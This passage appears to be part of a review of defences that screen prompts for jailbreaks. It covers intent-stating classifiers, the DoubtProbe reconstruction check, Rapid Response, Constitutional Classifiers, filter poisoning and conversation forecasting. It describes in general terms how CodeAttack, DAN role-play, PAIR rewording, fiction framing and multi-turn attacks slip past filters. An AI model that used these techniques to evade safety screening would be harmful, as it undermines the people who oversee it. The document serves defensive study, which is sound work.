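### Better labels, more text or the intent itself?

With the original labels, a model trained to imitate a teacher's reasoning scored 0.800. Using the students' labels for the same prompts raised the score to 0.811, and adding the students' intents raised it to 0.822, so better labels explain about half of the total gain. The intent adds only a short sentence to a reasoning text of well over 100 tokens, so extra length probably explains little of the gain from adding intents.

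However, a gain of 0.011 is about the size of the variation between training runs, since the ten runs of the preference method had a standard deviation of 0.010. Ferrao and colleagues also report that intents beat reasoning alone in 9 of 12 pairings of teacher and student model. They tried both human-written and model-written intents, and appear to have counted a win if either beat reasoning alone. If all three versions were equally good, at least one kind of intent would still win in 8 of 12 pairings on average.

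The much larger gain in the fine-tuning row, 0.082, has at least two possible causes. Stating the intent may help the classifier choose a label, or the classifier may learn more from a sentence than from a single word. The second explanation is quite plausible with so few prompts. Testing a classifier that is trained on intents but outputs only a label would help to separate the two, but Ferrao and colleagues report no such test.

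Longer reasoning alone doesn't seem to be the cause. Na trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on 127,465 examples with and without written reasoning, and it scored 0.8135 with the reasoning and 0.8142 without. When the model wrote its reasoning again, its verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs, so the verdict was mostly fixed before the writing started. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that models given further training on written explanations scored 0.7 to 1.6 points (out of 100) lower than models trained to reason in their internal activations.

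In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested adding an intent label without any reasoning text, on about 812,000 examples. The label raised F1 from 0.855 to 0.863 for prompts and from 0.847 to 0.848 for answers. However, their intents are only categories (normal, risky or attack) and largely repeat the safety label.

Training a screening model to state intent first probably helps a lot when a developer has around a thousand difficult examples and would otherwise train on labels alone. When the labels are good and the model already writes out its reasoning, the benefit is probably one or two F1 points, and may be less.

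### Wrong intents and harmless prompts that look like attacks

A model trained to state a prompt's intent can still be misled by a disguised prompt. On two test sets with many disguised prompts, 64% and 69% of the fine-tuned classifier's errors were harmful prompts that it labelled safe. In many of these cases, the intent it stated repeated the prompt's cover story. For example, it described a question about a poison as a lecture on an imaginary substance, which is how the prompt had presented it. The preference-trained version noted that the substance resembled a real poison and flagged the prompt.

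A classifier can state the intent correctly and still give the wrong label. One user asked whether the model was allowed to give instructions about illegal activities. The fine-tuned classifier described this intent accurately but labeled the question harmful, while the version trained by reinforcement learning wrote almost the same sentence and labeled it safe. An operator who reads the stated intents can at least see whether the classifier got the intent wrong or only the label.

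Model-written intents are a weak substitute for human ones on hard prompts. The students' intents scored 0.62 against each other for similarity in meaning, while those from an untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.50 against the students'. The judge that rewards faithful intents agreed with an expert on whether to reject an intent in only 74% of a sample, while a second person agreed with the expert 80% of the time.

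XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "smash" an exam. Intent-FT lowered the refusal rate on these questions for Llama and GPT-4.1-mini, but ARMOR raised it from 3.2% to 14.0%. ARMOR's policy may be partly responsible, because it forbids specialised financial, medical and legal advice as well as help with crimes.

ARMOR's training data could also cause false alarms that XSTest would not reveal. Many of its harmful examples have a label naming the disguise, but every harmless example has the label "no strategy used". The model can therefore learn to refuse whenever it finds a disguise, which would be bad for novelists and role-playing gamers. AIMS includes counterexamples, such as an elaborate survival story in which the user only wants tips on aiming in a video game.

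## Rebuilding the prompt from a summary and checking what was lost

The defences in the previous two sections depend on a model identifying the real request in a disguised prompt, and they can fail when the disguise misleads the model. DoubtProbe, designed by Yin and colleagues, tries to make use of that failure. It rebuilds each prompt from a summary and treats a poor match with the original as a warning sign.

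### How DoubtProbe checks a prompt

One auxiliary model does all the work, with separate instructions for each step.

1. It turns the prompt into a structured summary. The summary states the type of task, the user's goal and the overall complexity, and lists each block of text, code, data or constraints with a short preview and a size (small, medium or large). It also notes whether the prompt builds its content through steps such as encoding or reassembly.
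2. It rebuilds the prompt from the summary, without seeing the original.
3. It compares the original with the reconstructed prompt, ignoring safety. It blocks the prompt if the reconstruction drops or weakens important details, such as code, quoted text, role instructions, formatting rules or construction steps.
4. In a separate direct check, it reads the original and blocks it if it clearly asks for practical help with wrongdoing.

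If either the comparison or the direct check blocks the prompt, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the user gets the answer that the target model has been writing in the meantime.

The instructions for the first two steps forbid any judgement about safety. When summarizing, the model must not guess at hidden motives or call the request harmful. When reconstructing the prompt, it must not soften anything, refuse, or invent missing details. Without these rules, a mismatch might only show that the model had softened an unpleasant request, and a lucky guess might hide something the summary left out.

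In the instructions Yin and colleagues published, the direct check receives both the original prompt and the reconstruction, and must block if the reconstruction hides or softens a harmful aim. The two checks are therefore less separate than in most of the paper's descriptions, where the direct check reads only the original prompt.

### A harmless prompt and a disguised one

Suppose a user asks for a polite email of about 150 words telling a landlord that the boiler has been broken for three days. The summary records a writing task, the goal, the length and tone as constraints, and the three days as data. The reconstruction is a request for a polite 150-word email to a landlord about a boiler that broke three days ago. Nothing important is missing and the request is harmless, so the prompt passes both checks.

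Yin and colleagues describe a prompt from CodeAttack that looks like a programming exercise but stores pieces of a harmful request in the data inside the code. The summary described a code-completion task with three blocks of code and correctly mentioned a construction step. The reconstruction was a request for help completing some code, and it described the three blocks in general terms, without their contents. The comparison step blocked the original prompt because those contents were missing from the reconstruction.

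The reconstruction check never found out what the user wanted. It only noticed that the summary had failed to carry part of the prompt. This is why a model that accepts the cover story at the summary stage can still raise the alarm. (Yin and colleagues list the direct check on its own as passing this prompt in one place and as blocking it in another, so it is unclear whether the reconstruction was needed here.)

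### What the proposition proves

Yin and colleagues support the design with a short proposition. Let f be the step that summarises a prompt S, and g the step that rebuilds a prompt from the summary:

S′ = g(f(S))

Let φ(S) be some important property of the prompt, such as a detail in its data or the order of its steps. Suppose two prompts have the same summary but differ in this property:

f(S₁) = f(S₂), but φ(S₁) ≠ φ(S₂)

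If two prompts have the same summary but differ in a property that the summary omits, no rebuilding step can guarantee to preserve that property for both.

The proof is simple. The rebuilding step receives the same input in both cases, so it cannot tell which prompt it came from. If it always gives the same output, that output is wrong for at least one of them. If its output varies at random, it has the same distribution for both prompts, and since one reconstruction can't have two different values of φ,

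P(φ preserved for S₁) + P(φ preserved for S₂) ≤ 1

A step that gets the first prompt right 90% of the time will therefore get the second right at most 10% of the time.

The proposition doesn't show that hostile prompts lose more than harmless ones. It applies equally to an email about a boiler, and any summary much shorter than the prompt has to omit something. Nor does it show that the comparison will notice an omission, or that the omitted part will matter. The defence works only if

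P(mismatch | hostile prompt) > P(mismatch | harmless prompt)

by a wide margin, and only experiments can establish that.

### What each check catches

Yin and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, as both the target and the auxiliary model. They ran nine sets of harmful prompts, all fixed in advance, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. To measure false positives, they used 805 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval and 775 harmless but suspicious-looking questions from OR-Bench. They then removed one check at a time. The table gives attack success rates, with the false positive rate in the last column.

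| Version | Average of nine sets | DAN (personas) | PAIR (rewording) | Optimised prompts | CodeAttack | Harmless prompts blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 23.7% | 42.8% | 45.1% | 26.3% | 30.1% | 0.1% |
| Reconstruction check only | 10.8% | 42.3% | 34.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Direct check only | 6.0% | 32.6% | 4.9% | 1.5% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| Both | 3.3% | 24.9% | 4.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.9% |

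(For CodeAttack without a defence, the table gives the mean of the published rates for its four disguises. Yin and colleagues report an overall rate of 15.2%, about half of that, and use it in their average of 23.7%.)

The reconstruction check works as intended on code. Without a defence, about four fifths of the successful CodeAttack prompts disguised the request by storing it in a stack, a simple list-like data structure. This disguise worked 96.9% of the time. The direct check alone reduced that rate to 34.6%, and the reconstruction check alone reduced it to 0.2%.

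It also stopped about 86% of the optimised prompts that would otherwise have worked. This group includes GCG and a random-search attack whose prompts contain many rules about the form of the answer. A summary can lose a lot of detail from such prompts. But the direct check did slightly better on the same group, so the reconstruction check was not essential there.

The results for PAIR were the opposite of those for CodeAttack. The reconstruction check stopped about a quarter of the PAIR prompts that would have worked, while the direct check stopped nearly nine in ten. Adding the reconstruction check to the direct check did not improve the result.

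On DAN, the reconstruction check was close to useless by itself. It reduced attack success by half a percentage point, stopping about 1% of the attacks that would have worked. It also blocked 1.6% of harmless prompts, so the inequality above doesn't seem to hold for DAN. The published averages imply that the check let through about 5% of plain harmful requests, the same as with no defence, which is expected because a plain request is easy to summarise.

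On DAN, the two checks together lowered attack success more than their separate results can explain. If the full system blocked only what either check had blocked alone, attack success could have fallen by at most 10.7 points, to 32.1%, but the reported figure is 24.9%. Random variation between runs may account for some of the difference. The direct check may also block more attacks in the full system, because there it can look for a harmful aim that the reconstruction has softened.

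Either of the two checks can block a prompt. If their mistakes on harmless prompts were independent, the full system would block about 2.9% of those prompts. It blocked 1.9%, so the two checks seem to make many of their mistakes on the same prompts. Differences of a few tenths of a point don't mean much, because the refusal judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreed with the majority of human annotators on 89.6% of a sample.

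Yin and colleagues also tried making the safety judgement part of the comparison step, with no separate direct check. Average attack success was 4.8% and the false positive rate was 2.3%, both higher than with two separate checks. Most of the increase in attack success came from DAN, where it rose to 32.1%. A model may check for harmful intent less carefully when it also has to look for missing details.

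Some of the low rates are not due to DoubtProbe, because Qwen gave no harmful answers to one set of manually written jailbreak prompts, or to CodeAttack's cipher prompts, even without a defence. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured the size of this effect by counting a filter's blocks separately from the target model's own refusals. An existing text filter blocked 28 to 30 of 100 encoded attacks, and the target refused another 34 to 44, so the filter produced less than half of the refusals that would be credited to it in a results table. DoubtProbe's results on CodeAttack's stack prompts are convincing because Qwen answered almost all of those prompts when undefended.

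### Why fluent role-play gets through

DAN accounts for more than four fifths of DoubtProbe's remaining average attack success. Yin and colleagues attribute this to DAN prompts reading as coherent text. The prompts use a role or an invented situation to change how the model interprets a request, without breaking the request into pieces. The summary can capture both the role and the request, so the reconstruction repeats them and nothing appears missing in the comparison.

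For example, in one of their failures, a PAIR prompt asked for a thriller scene in which a character breaks the law and avoids being caught, with the process described in detail. The summary described a simple writing task with a single block of text, and the reconstruction was almost the same as the original. The direct check, which had to classify the prompt as fiction or a request for instructions, passed it as a borderline case. The target model's answer contained a usable procedure.

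Other defences that regenerate the prompt have the same difficulty. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six defences on open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, using 100 fluent single-turn jailbreak prompts for most of them. A defence that rewrites the prompt in several ways and takes a majority vote raised average attack success from 13.3% to 16.0%. Another, which hides 30% of the prompt's tokens and asks the model to fill them in, cut attack success from 56% to 28% on one of the two vulnerable models but raised it from 24% to 36% on the other. Pratap and colleagues argue that the visible 70% of a role-play prompt almost determines the rest, so the model restores the attack along with the text. If the restoration is that faithful, DoubtProbe has no mismatch to detect.

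DoubtProbe's benefit also depends heavily on the target model. Four of the six models in the same tests refused all 100 of these role-play prompts without any defence. DoubtProbe would have far fewer role-play attacks to catch on models like these, though the same models answered some harmful requests spread over several turns.

However, role-play may not explain all of the 24.9%. The DAN failure that Yin and colleagues present in detail is a plain question, without role-play, about using AI-generated messages to target undecided voters. The direct check passed it because it mentioned no deception or other clearly forbidden aim. Some political consultants would consider it an ordinary work question. If the DAN set contains many questions like this one, part of the remaining failure rate reflects disagreement about what counts as harmful. A result on a different set of manually written prompts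 also suggests this. With Llama-3.1-70B as the underlying model, DoubtProbe reduced those prompts' success rate from 26% to zero.

### Changing the underlying model

Yin and colleagues repeated the main tests with Llama-3.1-70B, another 2024 model, in place of Qwen. The rates without the defense also changed, so the comparison involves both a new target model and a new auxiliary model.

| Prompts | Qwen, no defence | Qwen, DoubtProbe | Llama, no defence | Llama, DoubtProbe |
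| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average attack success | 23.7% | 3.3% | 38.7% | 4.4% |
| Plain harmful requests answered | 5.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| DAN | 42.8% | 24.9% | 44.6% | 24.4% |
| PAIR | 45.1% | 4.9% | 75.6% | 8.5% |
| CodeAttack, stack | 96.9% | 0.2% | 98.5% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary instructions blocked | 0.1% | 2.2% | 0.3% | 6.8% |
| Suspicious-looking questions blocked | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 2.3% |

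Protection against attacks carried over well to Llama, especially given that Llama was already easier to attack. Yin and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from the two-check design, not a particular model.

Their conclusion is less convincing as it applies to harmless users. The average false positive rate rose from 1.9% to 4.6%, and nearly all of the increase came from ordinary instructions. DoubtProbe on Llama blocked 6.8% of AlpacaEval instructions, about the same share as the plain perplexity filter that Jain and colleagues tested in 2023.

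Both models also blocked more ordinary instructions than suspicious-looking questions. A check that overreacted to alarming words would probably do the reverse. Many of the false alarms may come from failed reconstructions, because an ordinary instruction may include a passage to edit or a list of requirements, while a suspicious-looking question is often a single sentence. This is a guess, since Yin and colleagues don't report which check caused the false alarms on each set. An operator could easily find out, because the comparison step records which rules it applied and the evidence for them.

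### Long documents, code and unusual formats

If failed reconstructions do cause false alarms, the published rates are probably too low for many real services. AlpacaEval and OR-Bench contain general instructions and questions and were not designed to test pasted contracts, program files or tables, which are common. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic through the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that the average request had grown to more than 5,400 tokens by late 2025, counting both the prompt and the answer. Programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones.

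Code is a particular concern because the summary gives only a preview and a size for each block, so a file of several hundred lines cannot survive intact. A programmer who pastes in three functions and asks for help finishing them would probably get much the same summary as the CodeAttack prompt described above. The reconstruction would likewise lose the functions' contents, and the comparison step is instructed to block the prompt when code goes missing. The model may use some common sense about which losses matter, but no published test measures how often it does.

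An experiment from software testing suggests that a short summary of code will nearly always lose something that matters. Hamidi, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Round-Trip Mutation Testing*, had GPT-4o-mini describe 40 Python functions in a few sentences and then rewrite each function from its description, ten times. In tests, only 2% of the rewritten functions behaved the same as the original when the descriptions focused on implementation details, and only 0.25% did when the descriptions gave the broad purpose. However, GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and about a third of the rewritten functions failed to run, perhaps because the model couldn't see the rest of the program. The percentages also don't translate into false positive rates for DoubtProbe, which compares text, not behaviour.

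Models lose more content from longer documents even when they don't summarize them. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, asked models to transform a document and then reverse the change, for example by splitting a set of accounts by category and merging it again. After one round trip, GPT 5.4 preserved 97.3% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens and 90.1% in documents of about 10,000 tokens, though the decline in between was uneven. The losses were also concentrated in a few cases. In the main experiment, which used documents of a few thousand tokens, about 14% of GPT 5.4's first round trips lost at least ten percentage points.

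These models were allowed to keep the whole document in its transformed version. DoubtProbe's summary is far more compressed, so it should lose more. Python files were the exception in Laban and colleagues' tests, since most models could transform and restore them almost perfectly. Together with the results of Hamidi and colleagues, this suggests that the problem comes from compressing code into a few sentences rather than from code itself.

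Unusual formats probably carry a similar risk. A harmless puzzle may contain a cipher, and a data-cleaning request may depend on the exact order of several transformations. Both contain the construction steps that the comparison is meant to detect, and a user who needs help with them usually needs every detail preserved.

If the summary copied code and attachments in full, harmless files would survive reconstruction and most of the false alarms would disappear, but the defence would be weaker. The data hidden in a CodeAttack prompt would survive too, so the comparison would not flag it. Only the direct check could then catch the attack, and on Qwen it missed about a third of the stack prompts. An operator whose users often paste in code or long documents should therefore measure each check's false alarm rate on a sample of their harmless prompts before relying on the published rate of 1.9%.

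## Predicting hostile prompts before they are sent

DoubtProbe and the other live checks described so far start when a prompt arrives. Prediction can start earlier, when an operator trains an input filter on attacks that a language model has written in advance. It can also happen during a conversation, when a model guesses where the exchange is heading and the system intervenes early if the likely outcome is harmful.

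### Rapid Response and variants of observed attacks

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that operators accept that a new attack will work at first, and concentrate on blocking repeats quickly. Attackers had publicly broken even some of the best fixed defences within hours of release. The paper's tests date from November 2024 and used models that are now old.

The method has four steps.

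1. The operator finds a jailbreak prompt that worked, for example by reviewing answers after users have received them.
2. A language model summarises the strategy behind the prompt, then writes a new prompt in the same style with a different harmful goal. It makes 1,000 such attempts for each strategy.
3. The operator mixes these variants with ordinary harmless prompts and updates the input filter on the mixture.
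4. The operator adjusts the filter's threshold so that it refuses about as many harmless prompts as before.

The prediction happens in the second step, which assumes that the next attackers will copy a strategy that works and use it for their own requests.

Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the variants. Only the fine-tuned filter included the threshold adjustment in step 4.

| Method | How it uses the attacks and their variants |
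| --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned filter | The operator trains a language-model filter (Llama Guard 2) further on them |
| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match them |
| Embedding classifier | A simple classifier learns from numerical representations of the prompts |
| Examples in the instructions | The filter sees the five most similar attacks alongside each new prompt |
| Protective suffix | A language model writes text that the system adds to the user's prompt to neutralise the attack |

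The experiments used six attack strategies and three target models (GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B). One test set applied the same strategies to new harmful requests. A second changed the strategies, for instance by switching to a different cipher, to imitate attackers who adapt.

The fine-tuned filter did best. After seeing one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the known strategies and by 93.6% on the altered ones. Text patterns cut the rate more than 15-fold on the known strategies after a single example, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered ones, as expected, because a pattern matches particular wording that an altered attack may not contain.

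Altered strategies still account for most of the attacks that get through, despite the impressive 93.6% figure. If both sets of attacks worked equally often without a defence, more than nine in ten of the attacks that still succeeded came from the altered set.

Training the fine-tuned filter on the full set of generated variants, instead of on repeats of the observed examples, lowered its average attack success rate over both sets from 12% to about 1.3%. The variants roughly halved the rates for the text patterns and the embedding classifier. The quality of the model writing the variants mattered less. The models ranged from 8 to 405 billion parameters, and moving from the weakest to the strongest lowered the fine-tuned filter's attack success rate by about 40%, though the rate did not fall steadily as the models got stronger. Stronger models barely helped the other methods.

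All five methods refused more harmless prompts than the original system, and the fine-tuned filter had the smallest increase. Peng and colleagues point out that their choice of data may partly explain this result. The harmless prompts for training and testing all came from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, so the filter may have learned what WildChat prompts look like. An operator with different users could see more false alarms.

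### How much damage happens before the update

A filter that learns from observed attacks can't stop the first ones. If people try a new jailbreak λ times a day with success rate s, and the operator takes d days to notice it and u days to update the filter, the expected number of harmful answers before the update is

λ × s × (d + u)

Suppose people try a new attack 200 times a day, half the attempts succeed, and the operator takes three days to notice it and update the filter. Users get 300 harmful answers before the update. If the new filter then cuts successes by 93.6%, about six attempts a day still succeed, and it takes about 47 days for them to produce another 300 harmful answers. In this example, the operator would gain more from responding a day sooner than from a somewhat better filter.

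Peng and colleagues accept that this makes the method unsuitable as the only defence when a single answer could cause great harm. It works better where each failure does little damage or an attacker needs many answers over a long period. The method also depends on who finds the jailbreak first, so they suggest paying outside researchers to report new ones.

### Attacks written from a list of rules

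In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted attacks without first seeing an example. They started from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for which kinds of content to block and which to allow. For example, the rules on chemical weapons block content about acquiring restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry.

A language model trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, writes prompts covering all the categories and then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The developers then translate and paraphrase this material and apply known jailbreak techniques to it, alone or in combination. They also give a model descriptions of known techniques and ask it to invent new attacks, including long ones and ones spread over several messages. They add a large pool of harmless text to limit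 false alarms.

The allowed categories are as important as the blocked ones, because without them a classifier could learn to flag any mention of chemistry. Sharma and colleagues consider the allowed categories essential for limiting unnecessary refusals.

An input filter and an output filter were trained on the resulting data. The output filter learns to predict from the first part of an answer whether the complete answer will be harmful, so the system can stop the answer partway through.

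Anthropic, where Sharma and colleagues did this work, invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field. The test had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all ten questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's, or fully detailed answers to more than six.

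That early version also refused far too many harmless prompts, so Sharma and colleagues built an improved one. In automated tests on jailbreak attempts held out from training, it refused more than 95%, while the same model without classifiers refused 14%. On real traffic to Anthropic's chatbot, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points.

These strong results come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the version with the high refusal rate, while the 95% and 0.38-point figures describe the later version. The 95% figure also combines the input and output filters with the target model's own refusals, so it is unclear how much of it comes from predicting prompts.

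### The 2026 successors

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that further testing had exposed weaknesses in the older design. Some attacks scattered a harmful request through harmless-looking text. Others led the target model to disguise its answer so that the output filter, which never saw the prompt, could not tell what the answer meant.

The researchers first replaced the separate filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. They still generated training data from rules and used no special training for the new role. An existing input filter worked well as an exchange classifier when given both the conversation and the answer.

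People then tried to find universal jailbreaks for three of the systems, using eight harmful questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk weakness if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Prompts sent by attackers | High-risk weaknesses | Weaknesses per 100,000 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
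| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the separate filters, but it is based on only two weaknesses. If the two were equally robust, the exchange classifier would do this well or better by luck about a quarter of the time. The two-stage system's similar rate makes the improvement more believable, although that test used different questions and rewards.

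In the two-stage system, the small classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the larger one. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't block anyone. Participants in the reward programme found no attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in full detail, but expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this system using automated tools and substantial effort.

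The final version adds classifiers that read the target model's internal activations. When Cunningham and colleagues ran it on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got the model to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

### What generated attacks can cover

A filter trained on generated attacks should do well on variants of known strategies and on the topics in its rules. Peng and colleagues tested such variants directly, and the human testing of Constitutional Classifiers gives good evidence for listed topics within one field. Neither study gives a reason to expect protection on topics missing from the rules, though operators can add a new topic to the rules and generate more data.

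New kinds of disguise are harder to cover. The altered attacks in *Rapid Response* were all variants of strategies the filter had been trained on. To measure protection against a new strategy, a researcher would have to leave one of the six strategies out of training and test the filter on it.

Experience with Constitutional Classifiers suggests that such a gap matters. The developers trained the filters on many techniques and combinations of them, and asked a model to invent more, but people still found disguises that worked. The main remedy was to show the classifier the prompt and the answer together, rather than to generate more prompts.

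A disguise that nobody predicted can still make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two disguises affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions. It fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore get worse help, though the difference between the two results suggests that some future disguise could reduce accuracy less.

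Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that attackers can corrupt a filter trained on observed attacks by planting poisoned examples among them. This is a practical concern because, as they note, Anthropic uses Rapid Response in its safeguards.

They tested two remedies. One was to have a language model inspect each observed attack before another model generates more like it. The inspecting model missed 10.3% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Cleaning the flagged examples worked badly, so an operator would probably do better to discard them and lose a few genuine attacks.

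The other remedy was to write the variants with a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the text it processes. This eliminated the effect in the one case Huang and colleagues tried, but they used fixed, handwritten examples and expect a more persistent attacker to do better. Neither remedy therefore makes observed attacks safe to use as training data without further checks, such as testing each updated filter on a broad set of harmless prompts before release.

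### Forecasting the rest of a conversation

Prediction can also happen while a user is talking to the model. The simplest way is to have a language model write several possible continuations of the conversation, run a classifier on each, and act if enough of them turn out badly. For a conversation so far, h, and L sampled continuations c₁ … c_L, the estimated probability of a bad outcome is

p̂ = (1/L) Σᵢ f(h, cᵢ)

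where f is 1 if the classifier finds the continued conversation harmful and 0 otherwise.

Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) used this method in *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation* to predict whether online discussions between people would end in insults or personal attacks. They sampled five continuations and took a majority vote. They first had to fine-tune the model on real discussions to get realistic continuations, because safety training made ordinary language models less likely to write offensive comments. A system that simulates hostile users would probably have the same problem.

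One set of discussions came from Wikipedia editors and the other from a debating forum on Reddit. In each set, half the conversations ended badly.

| Method | Accuracy on Wikipedia | Accuracy on Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, given four examples | 65.1% | 75.7% |
| Mistral-7B, trained to predict the outcome directly | 64.5% | 90.4% |
| Mistral-7B, vote over five continuations | 71.4% | 93.8% |

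(The best Reddit result also used labels for each speaker's tone and attitude. Without them, the accuracy was 93.1%.)

Sampling continuations improved accuracy, and sampling more of them improved it further. On Wikipedia, accuracy was 68.5% with one continuation, 70.2% with three and 71.4% with five. But forecasting hostility remained much harder than recognizing it. A small classifier was right 95.5% of the time when it saw the whole Wikipedia conversation, including any insult, but only 65.4% of the time when it had to predict the last message.

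Predicting further ahead was harder still. When a method based on the same small classifier saw only the first two messages, it was right 56.4% of the time with sampled continuations and 55.6% without them, compared with 50% for guessing.

The false positive rates can be calculated from the published accuracy and the share of bad endings caught, because the two outcomes were equally common. The best method wrongly predicted a bad ending for about 37% of the Wikipedia conversations that ended well and about 7% of those from Reddit. The Reddit task was probably easier, because the last message had either changed the original poster's mind or been flagged by moderators as a personal attack. GPT-4o predicted bad endings much more often, for 73.6% of the Wikipedia conversations, including nearly 59% of those that ended well.

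A majority vote over five continuations is also imprecise. If the model gives a conversation a 40% chance of ending badly, at least three of the five samples will still end badly about 32% of the time. An operator who wants to act only on near-certain cases would need a higher threshold and more samples.

### Faster simulation and the user's next move

Simulating many conversations with a language model is slow. In *Broaden Your Scope! Efficient Multi-Turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier system that needed 740 seconds of search for each turn. Their system, SCOPE, converts the conversation into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Small models then predict how those numbers will change after each reply and each user message, without writing out the messages. Another model scores the predicted numbers.

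SCOPE got better scores with one second of planning than ordinary simulation did with 70 seconds. Looking further ahead helped up to about four turns and then made little difference.

SCOPE uses its forecasts to choose among candidate replies, not to block users. Chen and colleagues tried to improve two qualities, harmfulness and the length of the user's replies. Their tests used 100 opening messages, with a language model playing the user for five turns. The results show that quick forecasting is possible, but a simulated user who isn't trying to break the system is a poor substitute for an attacker.

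More recently, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Speaks Louder*, had a model predict a user's next move from the conversation so far and a short profile of the user. The model chose among six moves: starting a new task, changing the current one, supplying information, correcting the assistant, setting its role or tone, and accepting the answer. Its predictions matched expert labels 71.4% of the time, compared with 87.9% for a model that could read the user's actual next message.

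Judging from the agreement statistic that Wang and colleagues report, chance agreement would have been about 29%, so the model did learn something from the context. But the six moves have little to do with harm, since a person correcting the assistant may be trying to improve a recipe or a weapon. The researchers had also removed toxic conversations from their data.

These three studies support the claim that a model can forecast some features of a conversation better than chance, but none of them tested jailbreak screening.

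### A forecasting test on real jailbreak attacks

In *SafeDream*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested forecasting as a defence against jailbreaks spread over several messages. Each message in such an attack may look harmless, but the conversation gradually leads the target model to a harmful answer. Their system reduces the target model's internal activations to 69 numbers per turn and uses them to compute a risk score rₜ between 0 and 1.

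One turn is weak evidence, so the system keeps a running total:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ), where Λₜ = log(rₜ / (1 − rₜ))

Here κ is the average value of Λ in harmless conversations. The total stays near zero if the risk is ordinary and climbs if the risk stays above average. For example, suppose κ is −3, a risk of about 5%. If three turns each have a risk of 27%, or a Λ of about −1, each adds 2 and the total reaches 6. With a threshold of 5, the system raises an alarm, although each turn looked more likely harmless than harmful.

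The system forecasts when the total is fairly high but still below the threshold. A small model simulates eight three-turn continuations of the conversation with messages from known attacks, and another eight with messages from harmless conversations. If the average total is sufficiently higher after the attack messages than after the harmless ones, the system raises the alarm early.

Yan and colleagues measured the lead, the number of turns from the alarm to the first harmful answer by the target model, Qwen2.5-7B (2024). A negative lead means that, on average, the alarm came after that answer. The ranges below cover three sets of attacks.

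| Method | Average lead, in turns | Harmless conversations flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SelfDefend | −0.35 to −0.07 | 11.5% to 23.8% |
| TARS (retrains the target model) | 0.31 to 0.55 | 4.2% to 5.9% |
| SafeDream | 1.06 to 1.20 | 6.6% to 8.0% |

SafeDream gave the earliest warnings of the nine methods compared, though TARS raised fewer false alarms. The harmless conversations in the test covered the same topics as the attacks, so a system could not succeed by flagging topics.

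However, the comparison did not include a separate detector that reads the whole conversation without simulating its future. SelfDefend and the other external filters judged each turn separately, so they were bound to have trouble with attacks spread over several turns. When Yan and colleagues removed parts of their system, they found that simulation accounted for most of the early warning and the running total for most of the reduction in false alarms. Forecasting does seem to give earlier warning, but a good detector without it might still stop as many harmful answers.

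*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) presents a detector that gives the dialogue so far a single score. The detector did better than Claude Opus 4.7 on unfamiliar data, and the paper lists reducing false positives as future work. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes several other detectors, including one that looks for the earliest turn at which the conversation has supplied a harmful capability.

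A system can also wait until the user has sent a request and forecast the target model's behaviour instead of the user's. *AERIC* (2026) reads the model's activations as the model writes an answer and estimates whether harmful text is about to begin. With a threshold set to stop at most 10% of safe answers in the calibration data, it flagged 47% to 74% of openly harmful requests within the first 64 tokens, depending on the model and test set.

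### Blocking people for messages they have not written

Training a filter on generated attacks raises few questions of fairness because the filter still judges messages users actually sent. Forecasting a user's messages raises more because the user may lose access over a message that exists only in a simulation.

The same conversation can continue in many ways. Wang and colleagues collected dialogues in which human annotators considered all six next moves possible. Someone who has asked several questions about a poison may be planning a murder or writing a mystery, and the next message may be the first to show which, so blocking the user before then removes the chance to clarify.

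SafeDream shows a less obvious problem. The hostile messages in its simulations come from a stored collection of attacks, so they are not predictions of what this user is likely to say. The probability of a harmful answer has two parts:

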